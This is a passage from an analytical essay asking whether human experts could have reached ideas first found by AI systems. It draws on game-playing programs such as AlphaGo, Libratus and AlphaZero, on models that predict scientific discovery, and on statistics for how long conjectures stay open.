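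Even without TD-Gammon, players would probably have returned to the split soon. For several years they had been running rollouts on a commercial program called Expert Backgammon. It did not play at expert level, but according to Tesauro its rollouts were usually reliable. Woolsey lists the programs Expert Backgammon, TD-Gammon and Jellyfish as sources of new insights into the opening. Experts could not have reached the correct judgement from their own games alone, but they probably could have with ordinary software of the early 1990s.

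### Moves that experts associated with weak players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. They often begin with a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, four lines in from each edge. The opponent can then invade underneath it, at the 3-3 point, and take the corner. Professionals used to consider this a bad move early in the game. Resigning in Sente (2021), a blog on Go strategy, explains that the invasion sealed the invader in and gave the other side a strong position facing the rest of the board. According to Asia Business Daily's *Go's 'SamSam'*, professionals saw it as the play of petty people who clung to their own territory.

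AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, reversed this opinion. The professional Michael Redmond noted in the American Go Association's E-Journal that AlphaGo invaded early in only two of the 60 games it played as "Master", a later version, but then did so about 40 times in 50 games against itself. According to another article in the journal, any strong player would have laughed at a weaker one for making the move a year earlier. By the time of that article, even Ke Jie, whom many considered the best player in the world, was making it, sometimes on the third move of the game.

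AlphaGo had also changed what came after the invasion. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) shows that the textbook sequence includes exchanges that make the corner safe but give the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out four of those stones. Its corner was slightly less secure, but the opponent gained only moderate influence, and AlphaGo could still finish the sequence later. The experts had thought of the invasion and may have been right to reject the version they knew, but they had not worked out the version that made it good.

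Top poker players had long dismissed very large bets because bad players made them for no reason. *Libratus*, a program by Noam Brown and colleagues, beat leading professionals in 2017, partly by betting more than the amount already in the pot. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way*, Brown said that with $100 in the pot, a person would usually bet $25 to $100, and perhaps $150 when feeling adventurous, whereas Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000.

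To make a large bet work, a player has to choose the right mixture of hands. Take a simplified last round with *P* in the pot, where one player bets *B* with either a certain winner or a bluff. An opponent who calls gains *P* + *B* if the bet is a bluff and loses *B* if it is not. Calling and folding are equally good for the opponent when the share of bluffs is

*q* = *B* / (*P* + 2*B*)

With 100 dollars in the pot, a 50-dollar bet should be a bluff 25% of the time, and a 1,000-dollar bet about 48% of the time. If the player bluffs more often, the opponent should always call, and if less often, always fold. A weak player who bets 1,000 dollars on a whim makes the same bet as Libratus but has a different strategy. Brown said the professionals left the competition intending to overbet more, and the practice has since become much more common in high-stakes games.

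When mainly weak players use an idea, its results make it look worse than it is. Suppose that weak players win 30% of their games against strong opponents, but 33% when they make a certain move. Strong players avoid the move and win 50% of their games against each other. The move helps, but in a database it would look harmful, because the players who make it win less often than the strong players who don't. To learn its value, a strong player would have to try it many times against the advice of every teacher, and might lose games and standing. A program that plays against itself can try it thousands of times with equal strength on both sides.

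Experts can also go on rejecting an idea after a machine has shown that it works. In Gunboat Diplomacy, a board game about European powers at war in which the players may not talk, Meta's program Diplodocus often played Germany as a naval power. This left its border with France weak, so the plan depended on France not attacking. In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, says that people learn with experience not to commit themselves so fully to one ally. He suspects that copying Diplodocus would improve his average result, but he still doesn't play its full opening, because he prefers consistent results and hates the thought of throwing away a game he might have done well in. A program trained only to maximise its average result will find many ideas of this kind, and it would be wrong to say that experts could not have reached them.

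### Counting the precursors of one move

The most ambitious claims that human players anticipated AI's ideas in Go concern the 1930s. In the autumn of 1933, two young professionals, Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen, launched a new opening style that stressed speed, scale and the centre of the board (Rapley, 2025, *Shinfuseki*). The Go writer John Fairbairn finds so many parallels between this style and AlphaGo's that he thinks professionals should go back to the old games and commentaries. One of his examples is a 1935 game in which both players fought over the centre (Fairbairn, 2017, *A further AlphaGo/Go Seigen parallel*).

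Fairbairn and another player tested one such parallel on a Go forum while discussing the commentaries on AlphaGo's games that dhu163 (2017) translated in *alphago self-analysis by fan hui*. The move they discussed attaches a stone directly to the opponent's corner formation, where players would more often slide a stone along the edge. The professional Chang Hao had learned that the attachment was suitable only for handicap games or as an expedient. Fairbairn pointed out that a database contained more than 1,000 games with the move, which Hashimoto Utaro had introduced in the 1930s and played for many years.

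The other player, who posts as Uberdude, replied that people often played the attachment when the opponent had another stone nearby, whereas AlphaGo normally played it even when the rest of that part of the board was empty. He searched for positions of that kind and found the attachment in 57 of about 13,790 games, or about one in 240, which made it the fourteenth most popular choice. He found 22 such positions in Hashimoto's own games, where Hashimoto had played the slide in eight and the attachment in two. In 20 games between two versions of AlphaGo, there were seven such positions, and AlphaGo played the attachment in five.

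There are therefore two, 57 or more than 1,000 precursors, depending on how closely the conditions have to match and whose games count. Fairbairn argued that great players who used the attachment so consistently must have considered it the normal choice. Hashimoto's record does not support this, though 22 positions are too few to rule it out.

Fairbairn's explanation of why the 1930s ideas disappeared is more convincing. He says nobody really refuted them, and players gave them up mainly because they were too hard to play. A move can be excellent for a player who follows it up accurately and poor for everyone else, so people who dismissed such a move may have been right not to play it themselves. It is also uncertain how much better the attachment is. One participant noticed that FineArt, another strong program, seemed to rate the slide higher.

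### What makes a precursor real

If any resemblance counts, almost every machine idea will seem to have a precursor. A Chess.com article, *AlphaZero*, correctly notes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, often sacrifices material, as human world champions do. But this similarity doesn't show whether a person would have found any particular sacrifice. Fairbairn also compares AlphaGo's play with the teaching of Takemiya, a former world champion, that players should care about the efficiency of their stones and let territory come naturally. That advice is so general that it fits many good moves and some bad ones.

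AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, shows how a loose comparison with earlier play can hide what was new. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. David Silver, who led the project, said that Go players learn to do this only on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo did it on the fifth. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37* noted that the shape was familiar apart from its distance from the edge. Fairbairn also found an unusual shoulder hit in a game from 1935. Players therefore already knew the shoulder hit, and AlphaGo departed from practice by playing it one line higher than they were taught to.

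A real precursor should meet three conditions:

1. It uses *the same move or mechanism*, including whatever follow-up makes it work.
2. Somebody chose it for *the same reason*, so that its success would not have been a coincidence.
3. Somebody used or proposed it in *the same conditions*.

The second condition matters for AlphaZero's rook's pawns. The program often advanced the pawn at the edge of the board all the way up to the opponent's king, and *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019) has a chapter on the habit. The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen had advanced his rook's pawns decades earlier, and Marin's *Learn from Bent Larsen* has a chapter on that too. In a win over the world champion Anatoly Karpov in 1980, Larsen pushed the pawn after the players had castled on opposite sides. He wanted to open a direct attack, which is the usual plan in such positions.

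AlphaZero also used the pawn for a slower purpose. *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (Nielsen, 2019) describes a game in which it advanced the pawn close to the opposing king after the queens were off the board, when direct attacks are usually much weaker. The pawn cramped the king for the rest of the game. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, used the idea against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in 2019. Carlsen was a pawn down with no immediate threats, yet Nielsen, who led Carlsen's team of analysts, considered Mamedyarov's position strategically lost, although the game ended in a draw. Larsen's win over Karpov anticipated the pawn's advance but not this use of it, and one game cannot show how closely the rest of Larsen's play matched AlphaZero's.

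A small experiment in game theory provides a much closer match. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose again and again whether to cooperate, and each is tempted to exploit the other. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that can enforce the relation

*s*<sub>X</sub> − *c* = *k* (*s*<sub>Y</sub> − *c*)

between the players' average scores, where *c* is the score both get if they never cooperate. If *k* is 3, player X gains three points above *c* for every point that Y gains, so Y can do better only by helping X even more. *AI Finds A Way* recounts that M-FOS, a learning method from 2022, found this kind of extortion without any prior knowledge of it. If the two results had come in the other order, the machine would have received the credit.

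| Machine idea | Earlier human version | Same move? | Same reason? | Same conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening split in backgammon | Standard play before the 1970s | Yes | Partly, since players wanted safety | Yes |
| Early 3-3 invasion | Textbook corner sequence | Only at first | Yes, to take the corner | Usually later in the game |
| Attachment in an empty area | Professional games from the 1930s on | Yes | Unclear | In 57 games |
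| Balanced overbet | Weak players' all-in bets | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Rook's pawn used to cramp the king | Larsen's win in 1980 | Yes | No | No |
| Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma | Press and Dyson's strategies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last idea clearly meets all three conditions, and it is also the only one in the table that experts had not rejected or neglected. The two facts may be related. The version of an idea that experts dismissed was often worse than the machine's, because it lacked the right follow-up or the right mixture of hands.

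MELVIN's setup that extended a technique from the early 1990s is a different case, because Krenn had never heard of the technique and so had not rejected it. Krenn and Champion call the principle that his group developed in 2017 a new way to entangle photons. That description is reasonable if the extension counts as the discovery, but an expert who knew the older work would have started closer to it than Krenn did.

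### A move that no professional had played

Some machine ideas have no known precursor even after a search. In one game, AlphaGo, playing as Master, faced a position that had occurred in 354 earlier professional games in a database. White had divided the right side with a stone in the middle in 160 of those games, and had also played on that side in another 147. Master instead enclosed one of its own corners, a move it made in four of its 60 games. Fairbairn reports that no professional had ever made that move in that position.

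If professionals had been choosing the move in one game out of 100, the chance of not seeing it in 354 games would have been 0.99<sup>354</sup>, or about 3%. So it was probably rarer than that, although the games are not really independent, because professionals copy each other. The database also leaves out private study, where players try moves they would not risk in a tournament.

Go Seigen may have anticipated part of the reasoning behind the move, though the move itself had no precursor. The professional Ohashi Hirofumi, whose analysis Fairbairn was following, reported that Go Seigen had insisted that dividing the right side was bad in this position. A player who believed that would have had to look for another move, and enclosing a corner is among the most familiar moves in Go. But another member of the forum, Bill Spight, doubted that Go Seigen held a firm opinion. A member of Go Seigen's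 study group had told Spight that Go Seigen often changed his mind from week to week, and Spight had found contradictory statements about the dividing move in Go Seigen's own books. If Go Seigen argued both sides, he would seem to have anticipated the AI's answer whichever side it took.

A backgammon play recommended by TD-Gammon is another candidate. In the final match of a major tournament in 1988, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double four and made what seemed the obvious play. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon later recommended using two of the fours instead to move two rear checkers from the 21-point to the 17-point, and a rollout estimated the gain at nearly a tenth of a point. Tesauro wrote that it was hard to imagine a good human player making any play but Sylvester's. This suggests that the idea was new to experts, but Tesauro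 doesn't report searching earlier games. The play was legal and easy to see, so a weaker player could have made it in a similar position without anyone recording it.

### Whether a rejected idea was within reach

Under the actual-effort reading, an idea was within reach only if people would have judged it correctly and used it within the stated time. A field that would have kept rejecting an idea for decades had not reached it in practice, even if one of its members wrote it down in 1935. The answer can differ under the assigned-expert reading, because an expert told to re-examine a rejected idea has already been given much of the judgement the field lacked.

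An idea's history gives some indication of how long experts would have kept rejecting it. Suppose that Go players abandoned an idea in the late 1930s and had not returned to it by 2016, about 80 years later. If the chance of a revival was the same every year, a rate of 3.7% a year would give only a 5% chance of such a long absence, so the true rate was probably lower. Yet at 3.7% a year, the chance of a revival within the next twenty years would be slightly more than 50%. At 1% a year, which fits the long absence better, it would be about 18%.

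These rates are probably too low for rejected ideas in general, because people do revive such ideas, and one they had revived by 2016 could not become a story about AlphaGo. In chess, Marin credits Larsen with rehabilitating openings and plans that theorists had long listed as dubious. In backgammon, the purists overturned the old preference for the split without a computer's help, and they were right to do so with a 2-1. Tesauro observed in 1995 that, over twenty years, experts in backgammon and Othello had come to see many of their nearly unanimous beliefs as errors.

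How long a rejection lasts also depends on the reason for it. The backgammon players lacked a good test, and they changed their minds within a few years of rollouts becoming available. An idea that is too hard to carry out may stay out of use until somebody can show how to play it. The march of the rook's pawn was easy to copy, but people still needed several examples. DeepMind published ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and 200 more a year later. In the spring of 2019 Mamedyarov still passed up a chance to plant a pawn next to Carlsen's king. According to Nielsen, the live commentators and the players at the press conference ignored the position. Two months later Carlsen used the idea against him. Since the best players in the world needed that long with AlphaZero's games to study, Larsen's old games alone would probably not have led them to it soon.

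### Why these stories give no rate

These stories, like the old lists of multiples, can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, because people mostly retell the ones with a striking precursor. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 machine ideas have a clear precursor, and that writers describe half of those but only 1% of the rest. They would describe ten ideas with precursors and about ten without, so a reader would conclude that half of all machine ideas had precursors when the true share was 2%.

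Searching for parallels adds to the problem, because a historian who looks through thousands of old games for anything that resembles AlphaGo will find some matches by chance. The 1930s style produced many unusual moves, and one forum member asked how many of them players had since discarded and how anyone could know which were right.

An unbiased count would begin with the machine's ideas. For example, researchers could take every opening move in Master's 60 games that surprised a panel of professionals and search older games for each one, using rules for matching positions that they had set beforehand. They would then report the moves both with and without precursors. Uberdude did something similar on a small scale. Before searching AlphaGo's games for the attachment, he wrote down what he expected to find and promised to publish the result either way.

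## Models of which ideas scientists would propose

The tests so far look for people who had an idea or came close to it. Publication records also show which topics each scientist has worked on, so a model can use them to estimate how likely scientists were to propose an idea that none of them had proposed. The link Don Swanson found between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome had gone unnoticed because hardly anyone read both literatures. These models are designed to find such gaps automatically.

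### A network of papers and people

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, applied this approach to materials science and medicine. They considered ideas of only one form, that a known material has a known property. For example, a compound may be ferroelectric (have an electric polarisation that a field can reverse), or an existing drug may treat a disease. Their method has five steps:

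1. Collect the papers from the five years before a cut-off date, and link each paper to its authors and to the materials and properties in its title or abstract.
2. Start at a property, pick a random paper that mentions it, and pick a random author or material from that paper. Then pick another paper with that author or material, and continue for up to 20 steps.
3. Repeat this random walk 250,000 times.
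4. Delete the authors from the walks and give the remaining sequences to a program that normally learns the meanings of words from their neighbours in sentences. It places a material close to a property if the two often appear near each other in the walks.
5. Take the 50 materials closest to the property as the predictions.

The walks simulate how scientists come across ideas. A step between authors stands for a conversation between collaborators, and a step between materials stands for reading.

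Suppose that two materials, A and B, are equally likely on chemical grounds to be ferroelectric. In the last five years, 100 people have written about ferroelectricity and 400 about each material. Forty of the 100 have also written about A, but none about B. Sourati and Evans measure this overlap by the expert density,

*J* = |*E*<sub>P</sub> ∩ *E*<sub>M</sub>| / |*E*<sub>P</sub> ∪ *E*<sub>M</sub>|

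where *E*<sub>P</sub> is the set of people who have written about the property and *E*<sub>M</sub> the set who have written about the material. For A, the density is 40/460, or about 9%. For B, it is zero.

The walks show the same difference. Suppose the walker picks an author from the first paper half the time, and 40% of those authors know A. If a quarter of their papers mention A, and the walker picks A from such a paper half the time, the chance of getting from ferroelectricity to A in two steps is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 2.5%. That is about 6,250 of the 250,000 walks. No walk can reach B through a single author, so B will probably be much further from ferroelectricity, although its chemistry is just as promising.

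### Tests on later discoveries

Sourati and Evans hid everything published after the cut-off date and counted how many of the 50 predicted discoveries scientists later made. They compared the results with those of an earlier program that used only the text of abstracts.

| What they predicted | Cut-off | Gain in correct predictions over text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds with three energy-related properties | 2001 | about 100% |
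| Existing drugs for 100 diseases | 2001 | 43% |
| Treatments and vaccines for COVID-19 | 2020 | about 250–280% |

In the COVID-19 test, 38% of the predicted drugs were in clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% of those predicted from text. By July 2021 the figures were 42% and 12%. These rates are 3.5 to 3.8 times those for the text predictions, which Sourati and Evans describe as 350 to 400% higher. About 7% of the drugs in the pool entered trials, so a random list of 50 would have contained three or four that did, compared with six on the text-based list.

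One correct prediction was that scientists would test the hormone progesterone as a treatment for COVID-19. Very few earlier papers connected progesterone directly with coronaviruses, but the walks often linked the two through research on sex differences in disease. Two trials of the hormone then began, partly because fewer women than men were dying of COVID-19.

In this test, a drug counted as a discovery if it entered a trial, whether or not it worked. For the energy-related properties, a discovery was the first paper to mention a compound together with words for the property. These criteria show what scientists thought worth trying, so they suit the question of whether experts could have reached an idea, though they would be poor measures of whether the idea was true.

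Not all the improvement comes from information about authors. Even walks without authors did better than the text program, perhaps because they also left out vague words. A separate test with a neural network isolates the effect better, and it shows that knowing who had worked with whom helped to predict what people would find. With authors in the network, 62%, 58% and 74% of the predictions for the three energy-related properties were correct, compared with 48%, 50% and 58% without them.

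The method is much weaker as a test of any single idea. By July 2021, its list contained 21 of the 279 drugs that people had put into trials. The list had only 50 drugs, so it could not have included most of the 279, and a drug's absence from it was hardly evidence that nobody would think of that drug. Expert density is also only weakly related to when a discovery is made. Its correlation with the date of discovery was statistically significant for 67 of the 100 diseases, but the average correlation among those 67 was only −0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

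### "Alien" hypotheses

The same network can be used in reverse, to look for promising ideas that people are unlikely to propose. For this, Sourati and Evans give each material the score

*s* = *β* *ŝ*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − |*β*|) *ŝ*<sub>2</sub>

Here *ŝ*<sub>1</sub> is the material's distance from the property, measured by the shortest path through the network, and *ŝ*<sub>2</sub> is its plausibility, measured by how similarly the literature uses the two terms. Both are standardised to an average of zero. The setting *β* runs from −1 to 1. Negative values favour ideas close to people, positive values favour distant ones, and at zero people have no effect.

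Suppose A and B both have a plausibility of 1.5, while their distances are −1.2 and 1.2:

| *β* | Score of A, close to many experts | Score of B, close to none |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 1.41 |

At 0.3, B is well ahead. Sourati and Evans call such hypotheses "alien", meaning they are scientifically promising but scientists are unlikely to imagine or pursue them until the distant future. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that people can understand and evaluate alien hypotheses, and absorb them into science, once somebody has stated them.

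As *β* rose, scientists later discovered fewer of the predictions, and for 70% of the diseases they took longer to make the discoveries they did make. These waiting times leave out ideas not yet discovered when the data ended, so the true waits must be longer. The predictions' average merit, which Sourati and Evans estimated from physical calculations and protein interactions, did not fall much until *β* reached about 0.4. They found the best balance with *β* between 0.2 and 0.3.

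But people do find many "alien" hypotheses. At a *β* of 0.4, scientists later reported 39% of the drugs the method proposed for endometriosis. For hypertension, the share even rose with *β*, from 3% at zero to 9% at 0.4. The label describes an idea's position relative to other ideas and doesn't predict that people will miss it.

Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, distinguish the collective habits that lead a scientific community to miss ideas from limits that all human minds share, such as the difficulty of searching through mixtures of many drugs. Their method corrects only for the habits. They leave the shared limits, which matter for the absolute reading of "out of reach", to future systems.

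### Coherent ideas that no community is placed to propose

Network distance hardly works in machine learning, where researchers publish on so many topics that almost any two ideas are within two steps of each other. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, replaced it with a trained model. They used a language model to break 16,068 papers on language models into short statements of method, and grouped these into 273 recurring "idea atoms". They trained one model to learn which atoms tend to occur in the same paper, a property they call coherence, and another to learn which atoms fit with the rest of an author's work. They call a combination available if it fits a group of authors well, not just one unusually versatile person.

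Their score for a combination *S* is

*F*<sub>β</sub>(*S*) = (1 − *β*) *z*<sub>C</sub>(*S*) + *β* *z*<sub>U</sub>(*S*)

where *z*<sub>C</sub> is standardised coherence and *z*<sub>U</sub> is standardised unavailability.

To test it, they rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible combinations of three. They then checked how many of the 2,424 combinations in papers from 2025 appeared among the model's top 10,000. With coherence alone, the list contained 762 of them, about 36 times as many as expected by chance, but most of these had occurred together before. The list contained only 29 of the 1,411 new combinations, compared with 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to unavailability (*β* = 0.4) raised this to 40, but the list still missed 97% of the new combinations that people published within a year.

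A high score may mean little. When the model gave coherence and unavailability equal weight, it ranked the combination behind the paper *Judge Decoding* first out of more than a million. But *Judge Decoding* appeared at a conference in April 2025 and had to be submitted the previous autumn, so somebody had the idea before the model's data ended.

The availability model also captures little about individual researchers. For authors it was not trained on, it scored about 0.55 to 0.56 at distinguishing their actual 2025 papers from other people's, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored higher, about 0.66, at matching authors to combinations of their own separate interests.

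### Language models that stop before a discovery

Some researchers train language models only on old text, which lets them test whether a model can reach a later discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Ordinary models cannot be used for this test because their training data describes the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to pick which of two candidate explanations reinterpreted the existing evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when the historical episodes had their usual names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the experimenters replaced the names. It still recognised relativity every time because the renaming left a famous formula intact.

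*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931, and proposes testing whether it can arrive at later inventions such as the helicopter or the Turing machine. The training text for *GPT-1905*, a smaller model, ends just before special relativity. Neither model is close to a working scientist in ability. Given examples of computer programs, models like talkie can write only one-line programs or small variations on the examples.

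Later facts also leak in through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Asking a model about later events can reveal such leaks, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events for this purpose. But a model that can recall almost no events will also seem free of leaks, so, as the paper points out, the test works only if the model can recall earlier events.

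Even with perfect data, a model's failure to propose an idea would be hard to interpret. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) withheld zero from small language models learning arithmetic. The models needed tens or hundreds of examples to learn how to use it. People did invent zero, so this failure shows a limit of the models, not of people.

A success would show that the old literature contained enough for that model to make the discovery, but not that people other than Einstein would have made it. The AI that disproved the unit distance conjecture was also trained on text from before its discovery, and its success did not show whether people would have found the disproof without it. Models trained on old text could stand in for people only if they tended to find early what people found early and to miss what people missed, and nobody has yet shown this.

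### Surprise and scientists' ratings

A different kind of study asks people to react to an AI's ideas. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, built a program that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them and looks for surprising results. It asks a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result. Suppose the model says yes eight times out of ten before and once out of ten after. The program's formula puts the model's belief at 9/12, or 75%, before the result and 10/22, or 45%, afterwards. Because the belief has crossed 50%, the finding counts as a surprise, and the size of the surprise is

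*D*<sub>KL</sub>(belief after ‖ belief before)

a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

In tests on four datasets, 67% of the findings that this measure counted as surprising to the model also surprised people. When the program instead used the model's direct answer on whether a finding was surprising, the figure was 11%. Three people judged each finding. Agarwal and colleagues call them domain experts, but the requirement was a master's degree or doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

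Two-thirds is a good result for a program that looks for surprises, but people might still have proposed the surprising ideas themselves. People can be astonished by the result of an experiment they designed. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were hypotheses that the model rated as likely to be true but the data did not support. If people also expected them to be true, the hypotheses were obvious ones to propose, and only the results were unexpected. An idea that nobody had thought of may also be unsurprising.

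In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to judge hypotheses from 26 language models. The models had derived these from the questions in the preprints, without seeing the hypotheses the scientists had proposed. A total of 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to adopt the idea.

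The scientists found an AI's idea less novel but more probable the more it resembled their own, and they were also more willing to adopt it. Probability counted for more than twice as much as novelty in that decision. This supports the assumption behind Sourati and Evans's method that scientists stay close to what they know. But none of the four ratings recorded whether the scientist had already considered the idea. It would have been easy to ask them directly, and useful because they may have had many ideas that they left out of their papers.

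### Do AI systems propose what people would propose?

If language models mostly imitate the literature, many of their ideas should be close to what people would propose anyway. There is some evidence for this. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, gave 102 papers in materials science and biology to 12 models from four providers and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. On a scale where identical texts score 1, hypotheses from different providers' models had an average similarity of 0.64 in materials science, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. In biology the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. When ten hypotheses came from ten models instead of one model, the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

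This comparison was between models, so it does not show that they converged on ideas people would have had. Artiles and colleagues come closer to showing that, because they found that combinations chosen by Claude and Gemini were, by their measure, more available to existing researchers than those chosen by their own method.

Bao and colleagues found that models that answer without a separate reasoning stage produced very similar ideas, but reasoning models differed more from one another and from people. Every model was also less likely than people to propose that an effect does not exist. The fact that a language model produced an idea therefore does not show that people could have reached it, especially if the system also searched, calculated and checked its work for days.

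### What a record of past attention leaves out

These methods estimate where scientists have focused, not what they are able to do. In the example of A and B, the model would correctly predict that people will try A first, but anyone told to test B could do so with the same equipment. B might be out of reach for decades under the actual-effort reading, but it is within reach almost at once under the assigned-expert reading.

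The result would probably be similar for the unit distance conjecture. Few people publish on both combinatorial geometry and towers of number fields, so a model would have rated the combination as unlikely. That rating would have described the field fairly, but the model could not have accounted for Jacob Tsimerman's earlier search for a counterexample in number fields, which he abandoned without publishing. It also could not have tested Melanie Matchett Wood's claim about what an assembled group would have found. Because of such gaps, Artiles and colleagues describe their measure as a lower bound on what is available to researchers.

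The models also need the parts of an idea to exist already. They can score a new combination of number fields and plane geometry, but they have no entry for the new construction in the AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. For the same reason, they cannot predict a new field. They also cannot predict a sudden shift of attention to an old one. Sourati and Evans made their COVID-19 predictions from the start of 2020, when the search for treatments was about to begin. A model run in 2018 would have had no basis for predicting that thousands of scientists would soon be working on coronaviruses.

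### Checking the predictions on AI-originated ideas

Nobody appears to have tested such a model on ideas that an AI found first. Two projects suggest how to do it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) scores proposed research questions by what scientists later did. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) freeze the evidence at a certain date and score forecasts once the outcomes are known. One of their tasks is to match an anonymous new paper to its author using the author's earlier work.

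To test an AI's idea, the researchers would give the model only the publications that came before the AI's result and have it estimate the probability that people would publish the idea within, say, five years. They should tune these probabilities on discoveries made before AI systems were widely used, since later work by people who use AI doesn't reliably show what people would do without it.

A model of this kind is hard to test on an AI's ideas because announcing an idea usually ends the human search for it. Some ideas can still be used, including results that a company withholds and those in AI-written papers that hardly anyone has read. If the model gives 100 such ideas a 20% chance each of appearing in human work within five years, about 20 should appear. If only eight did, the model would probably be overestimating scientists' chances of reaching these ideas, since a shortfall that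 large is unlikely to arise by chance.

A quicker test could use the AI results on Terence Tao's list of Erdős problems, 24 with known earlier literature and 57 without. Researchers could remove the earlier papers for the 24 from the record and check whether the model still rates those ideas as more accessible than the other 57. Some of the 57 may also have earlier literature that nobody has found, which would make the two groups harder to distinguish. Even so, if the model could not distinguish them, researchers would have little reason to trust its estimate for a single famous proof.

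## Estimating how long people would have taken

Anyone who says that an AI brought a discovery forward by decades is estimating when people would have made it without the AI. They can base the estimate on how long similar problems stayed open, the trend of earlier progress, or expert opinion. Estimates for a single result can differ enormously, so it matters how each one was made.

### How long conjectures stay open

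In December 2010, *New Scientist* looked at how long 18 mathematical problems had taken to solve and used those times to forecast when P versus NP would be solved. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The article put the chance of an answer by 2024 at roughly 50%. Readers objected that a list of solved problems leaves out the ones that take longest.

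Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times when some of the waits are not over. We don't yet know an open problem's waiting time, but we know it will exceed the time the problem has already been open. Suppose people have solved four of ten problems, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and the other six have been open for 50 years each. If all ten have the same constant discovery rate, the best estimate of that rate is the number of solutions divided by the total years the problems were open. That is 4/400, or 1% a year, which means an average wait of 100 years. Averaging only the solved problems would give 25 years, a quarter of that estimate.

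In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) repeated the forecast with 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of which had been settled by January 2012. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as the world's population. Most conjectures in such a list are recent, so the settled ones are mostly those that people settled quickly. If the true average wait were 100 years, the settled conjectures would have taken an average of only 33 years.

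The growth also provides a simple check on the rate. Suppose each open problem has a chance *λ* of being solved in any year. The number of solved problems then rises each year by *λ* times the number of open ones. If that number is also growing by 2% a year, the ratio of solved to open problems must be *λ*/0.02. Hisano and Sornette dropped waits shorter than 20 years, because their list probably missed many of those, and fitted their model to a ratio of 42 solved to 80 open. This gives a *λ* of about 0.01, the same 1% a year they found by simulation.

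Hisano and Sornette did not put much trust in the result. The list contains only conjectures famous enough for someone to record, and several other curves fitted about as well. They also put the chance that P versus NP would be answered by 2024 at 41%, which seems too high on their own model. At 1% a year, a problem posed in 1971 has a 41% chance of being solved within 53 years. But P versus NP had already been open for 41 of those years, and a constant rate gives only an 11% chance for the remaining 12. They say that they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, which would raise the 11% somewhat. The problem was still open in November 2026, as Scott Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

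*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Asya Bergal, describes a similar study by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The project listed conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated the list in 2020 and used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to estimate the share still unsolved at each age. If five problems were still open at age 40 and people solved one of them then, the estimated share falls by a fifth. An unsolved problem posed 30 years ago counts for the first 30 years and then drops out of the calculation. The resulting curve had a half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to a solution rate of 0.6% a year and an average wait of 169 years.

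At these rates, a problem has an 18% chance of being solved within 20 years according to Hisano and Sornette, and 11% according to AI Impacts. Both studies drew on Wikipedia, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources. Bergal warns that people may remember a conjecture because it was especially hard, which would make the estimated waits too long for ordinary problems. People may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated waits too short.

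To estimate human waiting times, later versions of these studies should treat a problem that an AI solves as one that people had not solved by that date. But the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that problems removed in this way are no easier or harder than the rest. If AI systems solve the easier problems first, people will be left with the harder ones, and the estimated rate at which people solve problems will be lower than it would have been without AI.

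### Using a problem's own age

With a constant rate of 1%, a problem that has been open for 80 years has the same prospects as one posed yesterday. In practice, we do not know a problem's rate, and its age tells us something about it. The simplest way to use that information starts by treating every rate *r* from zero upwards as equally likely. A problem with rate *r* stays open for *T* years with probability exp(−*rT*). After *T* years without a solution, high rates are therefore implausible, and the probability density of *r* is *T* exp(−*rT*). The chance that the problem stays open for another *t* years is the average of exp(−*rt*) over that density:

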